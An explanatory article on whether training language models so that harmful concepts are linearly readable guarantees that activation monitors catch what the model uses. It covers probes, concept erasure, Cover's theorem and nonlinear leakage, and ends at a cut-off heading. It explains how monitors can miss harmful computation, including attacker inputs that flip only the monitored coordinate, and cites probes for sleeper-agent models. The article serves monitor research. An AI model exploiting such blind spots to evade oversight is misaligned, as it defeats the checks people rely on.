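# Does making a concept linearly readable ensure that a monitor sees what the model uses?

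## How monitors read a model's activations, and the idea of reversing concept erasure

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal numbers, called activations, as it runs and raises an alert when they indicate unwanted behaviour. Companies that run large language models have begun to use these monitors to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The simplest monitors are linear. They multiply each activation by a fixed weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold.

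For a decade, researchers working on concept erasure have tried to remove information, such as a person's gender, from a network's activations. They have repeatedly found that the information survives after linear classifiers can no longer find it. Their findings are relevant to a recent AI safety proposal that aims to do nearly the opposite. It would train a model so that a linear classifier can easily read harmful concepts, then trust a linear monitor to capture the information behind the model's harmful decisions.

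### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

Almost all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

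$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer before and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector once the attention module has added its part. Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. A probe at layer 20 therefore has access to the accumulated work of the first 20 layers, and to nothing that the layers after it compute.

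### Fitting and testing a linear probe

A concept, in this literature, is a labelled property of an input or output, such as "this request is harmful". A linear probe scores an activation $h$ for a concept by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The weight vector $w$ has as many entries as the activation, so it also defines a direction in the space of activations. The score rises when an activation moves along $w$ and stays the same when it moves at right angles to $w$.

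To fit a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, runs the model on them and stores the activations at one layer. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$, without changing the model, until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind did this for its own models. They took activations from a middle layer and minimised cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts less probability on the correct label. Their plain linear probe scores each token in a prompt and averages the scores. A cruder method, which needs no optimiser, sets $w$ to the mean activation of the harmful examples minus that of the harmless ones.

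A probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it is weak evidence that a concept is linearly readable. An activation can have thousands of coordinates, and a probe with that many adjustable weights can match a modest set of labels by chance. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that high-dimensional activations carry a considerable risk of spurious correlations. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled examples and test the probe on those. A concept is linearly readable when a linear probe predicts it well on held-out data, even if not perfectly.

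Held-out examples can still resemble the training data more closely than real traffic does. Kramár's team used separate prompts for training, validation and testing, and also made every test set differ in kind from the training data. This stricter test mattered because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probes to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. For years afterwards, researchers usually used probes to learn what a network encodes, and no one's safety depended on the results.

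### From a score to an alarm

A probe becomes a monitor when an operator runs it alongside the model and sets a threshold for its score. If the score passes the threshold, the system can block the request, steer the model towards a safer answer or run a slower, more careful check.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for Reflection AI's Beam model in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The monitor scores every token as Beam processes it, and flags a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in held-out conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor in which a second language model read the text. The probe is not linear because it is recurrent, which means it carries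 a memory from one token to the next, but the threshold works the same way.

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless examples it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful examples it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people or programs that handle the alerts. If a monitor catches 93% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, then out of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 93 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Kramár's team gave false alarms the most weight when they chose their threshold.

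Researchers often compare probes by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose, so a probe with a very high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests at the threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable.

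Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* did a good deal to make linear monitors attractive. It describes a detector for "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then do something harmful, such as writing vulnerable code. The detector applies the difference-of-means recipe to activations from two texts. In one, the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and in the other it answers "no". The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not, with an AUROC above 99%, although the fitting examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. However, Anthropic had built these models to misbehave, and the distinction happened to stand out strongly in their activations. It might not stand out as strongly in a model that acquired a hidden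 policy some other way.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept from them, while disturbing the rest of the information as little as possible. It grew out of work on fairness, such as preventing software that ranks job applicants from taking account of their gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They found a "gender direction" from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", and set every gender-neutral word's component along that direction to zero. Afterwards, raters judged only 6% of the analogies that the vectors produced to be stereotypical. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked direction with a learned one and extended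 the approach to text classifiers. Their method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier beats a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness. They tested the method on a program that predicts people's professions from online biographies. With inputs from the language model BERT, the average gap between men and women in how often the program identified the right profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

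Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover a concept after these procedures. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained one to recover each word's original gender association from the word vectors that Bolukbasi's team had edited. Its accuracy was 88.88%, compared with 98.25% before the edit. In the word-vector experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, erasure reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They expected this, since their method was meant to remove only what a linear classifier can use. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. They tested erasure on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). After a standard linear erasure method, LEACE,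 a nonlinear probe still beat always guessing the most common label by 18 to 19 percentage points on average, although linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy. Their own nonlinear method brings the same probe close to chance. They present this as a measurement with one kind of probe, and it does not guarantee that another method of reading the activations would find nothing.

### The reverse proposal

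Erasure researchers tried to make a concept unreadable, and they naturally checked whether a linear probe failed to find it. Under the reverse proposal, a developer would reward a model during training for representing "this request is harmful" or "this answer is deceptive" in a form that a linear probe picks up easily, and would check that the probe succeeds. In deployment, a linear monitor would look for that representation and stop the model when it appears.

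The forum post *monitorability as a training objective* proposes to "train models to be monitorable, then gate actions on what you can read". The idea is at an early stage, since the post's experiments use a linear probe to try to decode small models' positions on a grid, and a simulated tool-using agent is named as the next test. Related work already uses probe scores to train language models. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers have used them as penalties, as rewards and as labels for which of two answers is better. This work usually aims to make the model behave well, with keeping it readable as a further requirement. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* says that using such probes to instil safe behaviour is largely unexplored.

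The proposal's first attraction is that probes are cheap to run. A second language model used as a monitor has to process all the text again, which can double the cost if it is as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed. Anthropic turned to linear probes for this reason when it looked for cheaper versions of its constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen for harmful requests. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues, which were not linear, matched a prompted language model at detecting cyber misuse for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini.

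Linear probes are also about as simple as a classifier can be. For the largest activations in the experiments of Avitan and colleagues, which have 5,376 coordinates, a linear probe needs 5,377 numbers; the recurrent monitor at Reflection AI has about 350,000. With a linear probe, an auditor can work out exactly how much each coordinate contributed to an alert. The auditor can also compare the probe's direction with other known directions, or remove it from the activations while the model runs (an ablation) and watch what changes. Belinkov reports experiments that gave probes random labels, which a probe can match only by memorising them. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on this task and linear ones did not, so a linear probe's success is better evidence that the information lies in the activations. Linear probes lose some accuracy, and Reflection AI's team gave up the usual linear readout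 to regain it.

Finally, many concepts in language models seem to be linear already. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, with the position of an activation along that direction measuring how strongly the concept is present. In its strong version the hypothesis covers all concepts, and an activation is approximately a sum

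$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

in which each $\phi_i$ is the direction of one concept and $\alpha_i$ its strength for the input at hand. The weak version says only that some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version: linear probes succeed across many models and concepts, and adding a direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. They also list counterexamples, among them features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Harmfulness looks like one of the favourable cases. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions for harmful intent from 100 labelled examples per class and could tell harmful from harmless requests in 12 models. These included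 models without any safety training and models from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. If so much is readable without any special effort, training for readability may not have to change a model very much.

What the developer wants from all this is a monitor that captures the decision-relevant signal, the information in the activations on which the occurrence of the harmful behaviour depends. Getting from "a linear probe works" to that conclusion takes four separate claims:

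1. The concept is readable: a linear probe predicts it well on held-out activations.
2. The probe reads that concept, and not some other property that went along with it in the labelled examples.
3. The model uses what the probe reads, so that changing this information inside the model changes the output.
4. No other route to the behaviour exists: the model cannot produce the harmful output by way of information that the probe does not read.

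For a monitor that detects cyberattacks, claim 1 is true if the probe ranks new malicious requests above new harmless ones. Claim 2 requires that the score follow malicious intent rather than, say, the names of hacking tools, which also appear in network defenders' everyday work. Claim 3 requires that the model's decision to help the attacker depend on the quantity the probe measures. Claim 4 requires that the model have no second representation of the request, at another layer or in another form, that it could use to write the same attack code while the probe's score stayed low.

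## What linear separability says, and what a guarantee would need

Under the formal definitions, making a concept linearly readable establishes much less than erasing it does, so the two are not exact opposites.

### Linear separability

Take a finite set of activations, each labelled harmful or harmless. The concept is linearly separable in that set if some weight vector $w$ and constant $b$ satisfy

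$$w \cdot h + b > 0 \ \text{ for every harmful } h, \qquad w \cdot h + b < 0 \ \text{ for every harmless } h$$

Linear separability means that some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all the harmful activations on one side and all the harmless ones on the other.

Linear separability is defined for one dataset at one layer. A single new example can destroy it, and so can the next layer's computation. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that a linear map followed by a shift preserves separability if it never sends two different activations to the same point. The nonlinear functions that networks apply between such maps can create or destroy separability.

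### Linear guardedness and the LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the matching definition for erasure. Activations linearly guard a concept when no linear predictor of the concept from those activations achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used. Cross-entropy is convex, meaning that the loss at an average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their losses.

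Their main theorem is that linear guardedness holds if and only if the classes have the same mean activation:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmful}] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmless}]$$

If the classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score at the class's mean activation. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss is at least as high as if every example sat at its class mean. If the means are equal, every example would then get the same score, as with a constant guess. The converse holds under cross-entropy. If a constant guess is already the best linear predictor, the slope of the loss at zero weights must be zero. That slope is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the means must be equal.

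LEACE, the erasure method, equalises the means with the smallest possible edit:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

The formula works from right to left. It first subtracts $\mu$, the mean activation. The matrix $W$ then "whitens" the result, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. The projection $P$ keeps only the directions correlated with the label. For a two-class concept there is one such direction, the whitened difference between the class means. Finally, $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the method subtracts the result from the original activation. Among all linear edits (with a shift) that achieve guardedness, this one moves the activations least in mean squared distance.

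The whitening lets LEACE erase a concept while changing the activation less. For example, let the activation be $(a, a+z)$, where $z$ is the concept, $a$ is something unrelated, and each is independently $+1$ or $-1$. Only the second coordinate varies with $z$. Setting it to zero would erase the concept, but would also remove the $a$ in that coordinate. LEACE uses the first coordinate to remove only $z$ from the second, which leaves $(a, a)$. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the coordinate to zero. The difference can be large in practice. When Belrose's team erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the iterative method from *Null It Out* removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always choosing the most common one.

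The restriction to convex losses matters for monitors because a monitor applies a threshold, and counting errors at a threshold is not a convex loss. Suppose harmful activations lie at $-1$ or $+1$ on some coordinate, equally often, and harmless ones lie at 0. The two groups have equal means, so linear guardedness holds. But a monitor that flags values above 0.5 would catch half the harmful cases with no false alarms, and a nonlinear reader that squared the coordinate would catch all of them.

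### Information relative to a class of readers

Whether an activation "contains" a concept depends on what is trying to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence explicit with a quantity called V-information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of readers, functions that take an activation and return a probability for each label. The V-information that $h$ carries about a label $Z$ is

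$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach using the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without it. For two equally common labels, V-information ranges from 0 bits, when the activation doesn't help predict the label, to 1 bit, when some reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can use it to predict the label with near certainty.

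If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, the two can differ greatly. Xu's team give the example of intercepted coded messages. These have as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text would, but they reveal almost nothing to a reader without the computing power to break the code. Decoding a message therefore increases its V-information about the plans, even though no processing can increase its mutual information with them.

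The layers of a network can likewise turn information about a concept that was present but inaccessible into a form that a linear reader can use. Training for linear readability encourages this. It does not have to add information about harm to the activation or remove any other form in which the activation already carries that information.

Linear guardedness means that V-information is zero for the class of linear readers. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define guardedness this way but allow a small remainder. They also warn that information and accuracy don't always match. A reader that always gives the correct label a probability of 51% is never wrong, but it gains only about 0.03 bits over guessing.

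### Why one successful reader proves less

Guardedness is a claim about every linear reader, whereas separability is a claim that one linear reader exists. If guardedness fails, it follows only that the class means differ, perhaps by very little. Suppose harmful and harmless activations each follow a bell curve along the probe's direction, with means a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The concept is not linearly guarded, but the best linear probe classifies only 52% of a balanced set correctly.

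Adding readers to the class $\mathcal{V}$ makes an erasure result stronger, since more readers have to fail. If $\mathcal{V}$ included whatever functions the model itself applies to the activation, successful erasure would mean that the model could not use the concept there. Belrose and colleagues note that guardedness limits a model only if $\mathcal{V}$ is expressive enough relative to that model. A readability result becomes weaker as readers are added, since only one of them has to succeed. Whatever $\mathcal{V}$ contains, a readability result does not show what the attention modules, MLPs and output layer that take the activation as input do with the concept. The monitor can succeed while those parts use another copy of the information, use something else, or ignore the concept.

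The proviso matters even for erasure. Belrose's team applied LEACE to BERT's activations for the online biographies described earlier, so that linear classifiers could no longer recover gender. The gap between men and women in how often a profession classifier was right fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they fitted a new profession classifier to the edited activations. If a guarantee about all linear classifiers still allows this much variation downstream, the success of a single linear classifier constrains what happens there far less.

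### When separability comes for free

A probe with thousands of weights can match a modest set of labels by chance, and it is possible to calculate how large that set can be. The mathematician Thomas Cover is known for a 1965 theorem that counts how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had set out the count a year earlier, noting that several others had proved it before him. Suppose that there are $N$ points and that the probe has $m$ adjustable numbers, counting its constant. Of the $2^N$ possible labellings, the number that are linearly separable is

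$$C(N, m) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, with no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane.

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) derives $C(N, m)$, the number of labellings of $N$ points that a hyperplane with $m$ adjustable numbers can separate, by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two separable labellings. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one adjustable number, which gives the recursion $C(N+1, m) = C(N, m) + C(N, m-1)$. In a plane, where $m = 3$, all 8 labellings of three points are separable, and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points are. If the four points are the corners of a square,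 the two exceptions are the labellings in which neighbouring corners always have different labels.

Every labelling is separable when $N$ is no larger than $m$. Half are separable at $N = 2m$, and the share falls quickly beyond that. The activations in the experiments of Avitan and colleagues have 5,376 coordinates, so a linear probe could separate any labelling of up to 5,377 points in general position, including one decided by coin flips. It could separate half the labellings of 10,754 points, but fewer than one in a trillion for 12,000. A few hundred labelled prompts are therefore far too few for separability to be informative. Real activations often cluster, which can break the general-position condition, but a developer can't count on that to make the test harder.

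Cover also asked what a separating hyperplane implies about new points. He called a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that separate the training set could put it in either class. With random labels and no more than two training points per coordinate, nearly every new point is ambiguous when the number of coordinates is large. With ten training points per coordinate, about one in nine new points is ambiguous by his formula. Cover set aside two things that help in practice. Points in the same class tend to cluster in real data, and training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Testing on new examples is the only way to tell whether these help enough.

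### Held-out tests and control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out examples exposes memorisation, as *To See or To Please* (2026) demonstrates in models that process both images and text. The paper reports that linear probes could tell from a model's activations whether the input included the real image, with a held-out accuracy of at least 0.99 at the best layers. When the researchers gave 1,000 of the same activations random labels and repeated the procedure, average held-out accuracy fell to between 0.478 and 0.486 in the three models they tested, about what guessing would give.

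Random labels can still carry over to held-out data if they follow a pattern that the probe can pick up. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such a pattern on purpose. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags had nothing to do with grammar, but most words in the test sentences also occurred in training, so a probe that could recognise words could do well. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally good at the real task:

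| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Even the linear probe's 71.2% reflects a lot of memorised vocabulary. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4.

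A control task is useful only to the extent that it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. For a harm monitor, a comparable control might give each topic or prompt template a random label.

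*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible method is pure memorisation. Selectivity is therefore best used to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. A high value makes that unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe has found.

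### Three conditions for a guarantee

What would a developer need in order to trust the monitor? Let $s$ be its score. There are three conditions, each ruling out failures that the one before it allows:

1. Coverage: the monitor fires whenever the harmful behaviour occurs in deployment.
2. Sufficiency: given $s$, nothing else in the activation helps to predict the behaviour.
3. The causal condition: changing the activation while holding $s$ fixed never changes whether the behaviour occurs.

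A monitor that flags everything has perfect coverage, so this condition is useful only together with a limit on false alarms. Wei and colleagues provide a way to measure the trade-off on a fixed dataset. They take the smallest number of harmless examples that a linear monitor must flag in order to flag every harmful one, divide it by the number of harmful examples, and subtract the result from 1. If a monitor that catches all 100 harmful examples has to flag at least 30 harmless ones, the measure is 0.7. It equals 1 only when the classes are linearly separable.

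In deployment, however, a monitor receives inputs from outside any fixed dataset. If it misses none of 1,000 harmful test cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Even this bound assumes that harmful cases in deployment resemble those in the test.

Sufficiency has a precise form in V-information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what an activation adds to something already known. With the monitor's score as the known quantity and the behaviour as $Y$, the measure is

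$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid s) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid s) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid s, h)$$

To estimate it, a researcher fits one reader to the score alone and another to the score and the activation together, then compares their losses on held-out data. The score is sufficient only if the difference is zero. Hewitt's team used this method to separate the information a language model's later layers add from the information in the word itself. Information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in RoBERTa's later layers, but only the part available from the word alone was fading.

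If the monitor is already the best linear reader of the behaviour on some dataset, other linear readers can't improve on it there, so the difference is automatically zero. A serious test of sufficiency therefore needs nonlinear readers, or data unlike the data used to fit the probe. A guarantee also needs coverage, because if nothing in the activation predicted the behaviour, even a worthless score would pass the sufficiency test.

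Coverage and sufficiency both depend on which activations occur, and a new type of attack can change that. The causal condition concerns what the model computes from an activation, so if it held for every activation the model could produce, it would also hold for untested inputs. But the causal condition is very demanding. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the probe-invisible subspace as the set of directions in which an activation can move without changing any probe's score. For a single linear probe, that is every direction perpendicular to $w$. With 5,376 coordinates, this subspace has 5,375 dimensions, and the causal condition requires that no movement within it ever switch the behaviour on or off. The condition must also cover the activations at other tokens and any route around the monitored layer, because the model could carry the decision through those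 instead.

### A monitor and a model that read different coordinates

An activation with two coordinates can show how one condition can hold without another. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, considers a model that writes a binary variable $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. Let $y = 1$ mean the request is harmful. Suppose the monitor reads coordinate 1 and fires when it equals 1, while the model reads coordinate 2 and produces harmful output when it equals 1.

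In training the coordinates always agree. The concept is linearly separable, the monitor's AUROC is 1, and held-out examples from the same source reveal no errors. In deployment, suppose that some unfamiliar feature of the inputs flips coordinate 1 in 5% of cases, whether or not the request is harmful, and leaves coordinate 2 alone. The monitor now misses 5% of the harmful cases and flags 5% of the harmless ones. If half the cases are harmful, the figures are:

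| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases the monitor misses | 0% | 5% |
| Information in the score about the behaviour | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| Information that coordinate 2 adds | 0 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Can changing coordinate 2 alone change the behaviour? | Yes | Yes |

Coverage and sufficiency hold in training but fail in deployment. The causal condition fails from the start, because moving the activation from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ leaves the score at 0 but produces the harmful output. The training data contain no such activation, so a researcher would have to change the coordinates separately to find the problem. Deleting coordinate 1 alone would not erase the concept, because the copy in coordinate 2 would remain.

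The 5% could also rise. An attacker who found inputs that set coordinate 1 to 0 without affecting coordinate 2 could get every harmful request past the monitor.

A different probe might have done better, but the training data give no reason to choose it. Any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ with a positive sum separate $(1,1)$ from $(0,0)$, given a suitable threshold. Some of these probes group $(0,1)$ with $(1,1)$ and others group it with $(0,0)$, so that activation is ambiguous in Cover's sense. Only a probe with $w_1 = 0$ satisfies the causal condition, and it scores the same on the training data as the probe that reads the wrong coordinate.

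## Nonlinear leakage: information that a linear reader misses

In the last example, the monitor and the model read different coordinates, but both were linearly readable, so a researcher who probed the model's coordinate would have found the concept there. Nonlinear leakage is information about a concept that a nonlinear reader can recover from activations but no linear reader can.

### Four clusters

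Let an activation have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Call a request harmful when the coordinates have the same sign, so that their product is $+1$:

| Activation | Product | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $+1$ | harmful |
| $(-1, -1)$ | $+1$ | harmful |
| $(1, -1)$ | $-1$ | harmless |
| $(-1, 1)$ | $-1$ | harmless |

Both classes have the mean activation $(0, 0)$, so by the LEACE theorem no linear predictor does better than a constant guess, and a probe fitted with cross-entropy ends up with zero weights. Every linear probe, whatever its weights, has an AUROC of 0.5. This is because each class consists of two opposite points, so its scores are symmetric around the probe's constant term, and a harmful example outranks a harmless one as often as the reverse.

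A linear monitor can still catch half the harmful requests with no false alarms by flagging only $(1, 1)$, which makes it 75% accurate. No line does better, because every line misclassifies at least one of the square's four corners.

A neural network needs only two hidden units to get every case right. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ equal $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{relu}(-x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

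equals 1 for both harmful points and 0 for both harmless ones. The MLP in a single layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, so a computation like this would cost it almost nothing.

### Adding a readable copy

Suppose the activation also has a third coordinate, $x_3$, that equals the product 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise, at random. The concept is now linearly readable. A probe fitted with cross-entropy puts all its weight on $x_3$. Flipping the signs of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes neither the label nor $x_3$, so any weight on those two coordinates hurts at least as much as it helps. The probe's held-out accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.9.

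Suppose the monitor reads the copy while the model decides what to do from the product. Out of 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, the expected counts are:

| | Copy is $+1$: monitor fires | Copy is $-1$: monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Product is $+1$: model writes the attack | 450 | 50 |
| Product is $-1$: model gives a harmless answer | 50 | 450 |

The monitor and the model part ways in 100 cases. In 50 of them the model writes an attack and nobody hears about it.

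A developer who ran the sufficiency test from the previous section could easily miss the problem. The score carries 0.53 bits about the behaviour. The rest of the activation adds 0 bits when the developer uses linear readers, but it adds the remaining 0.47 bits when the reader can multiply two coordinates.

### Why the largest of several linear scores is not linear

In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues showed that hiding a concept from linear probes does not generally hide it from the next linear layer, although it does in a narrow case. Erasure researchers had hoped it always would. Even if no linear probe can find gender in an activation, a linear classifier that predicts a person's profession from that activation may still act on gender. This is possible because processing can increase V-information, so a classifier's output can reveal more to a linear reader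 than its input did.

The narrow case has a concept with two values and a downstream classifier with two possible answers. The proof also restricts readers to a simplified kind that outputs one of two fixed probabilities, say 75% or 25%, depending on which side of a hyperplane the activation falls on. If such readers can extract less than $\varepsilon$ bits about the concept from the activation, they can also extract less than $\varepsilon$ bits from the classifier's answer. This is because the answer depends only on which side of one hyperplane the activation falls on, so another reader of the same kind could produce the same output directly from the activation.

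The result doesn't hold without the simplification. The four clusters are guarded against ordinary linear probes, which can report any probability, but a binary classifier that answers "yes" only at $(1, 1)$ does so for half the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so its answer carries 0.31 bits about the concept. This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the simplified readers can detect some of the concept in the four clusters. Their probability jumps at the hyperplane, as a monitor's threshold does.

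A second result from Ravfogel's team is easier to apply because it is stated in terms of accuracy. Suppose both values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the value more than 2 percentage points better than guessing. Then the share of "yes" outputs from any yes-or-no linear classifier differs by at most 4 points between the groups with each value. This holds no matter how unevenly the groups are spread across the task's labels.

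With more than two answers the protection can disappear. Take a classifier with one linear score for each quadrant of the plane:

$$s_1 = \alpha(x_1 + x_2), \quad s_2 = \alpha(-x_1 + x_2), \quad s_3 = \alpha(-x_1 - x_2), \quad s_4 = \alpha(x_1 - x_2)$$

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At $(1, 1)$ the scores are $2\alpha$, $0$, $-2\alpha$ and $0$. With $\alpha = 5$ the first answer gets a probability of 99.99%, and at each of the other corners the matching answer gets the same probability. The most probable answer identifies the quadrant, which determines the label. Answers 1 and 3 mean harmful, and answers 2 and 4 mean harmless.

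Each score is a linear function of the activation, so no weighted sum of the four scores reveals the concept. The nonlinearity comes from choosing the largest. One answer beats another on one side of a hyperplane, but it has to beat all the others to win, so it wins only in a region where several half-planes overlap. Here each region is a quadrant, and a reader of the answer is free to group opposite quadrants together, which no single hyperplane can do. The same thing happens with just two of the scores, since

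$$\max(x_1 + x_2,\ -x_1 - x_2) = |x_1 + x_2|$$

which is 2 at both harmful points and 0 at both harmless ones.

The general theorem applies to any data that hyperplanes can divide into regions so that all the points in each region share a label. No matter how well a linear eraser has guarded such data, some multiclass softmax classifier makes predictions that reveal arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 bit about the concept.

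Ravfogel and colleagues tested the theory on BERT's activations for the online biographies, after a linear eraser had removed gender. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions revealed little about gender. The team then trained multiclass classifiers with arbitrary labels, chosen so that a second classifier could infer gender from the predicted label. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. Because these labels were chosen to leak gender, an ordinary profession classifier may leak less. For a monitor, whether a leak exists matters more than how much an ordinary classifier leaks, because attackers will look for one.

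A language model ends in a classifier of this type. Its output layer computes a linear score for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A model with the four clusters in its last layer could begin one kind of harmful answer at $(1, 1)$ and a different kind at $(-1, -1)$ without forming a linear representation of "harmful".

### What survived in the word vectors

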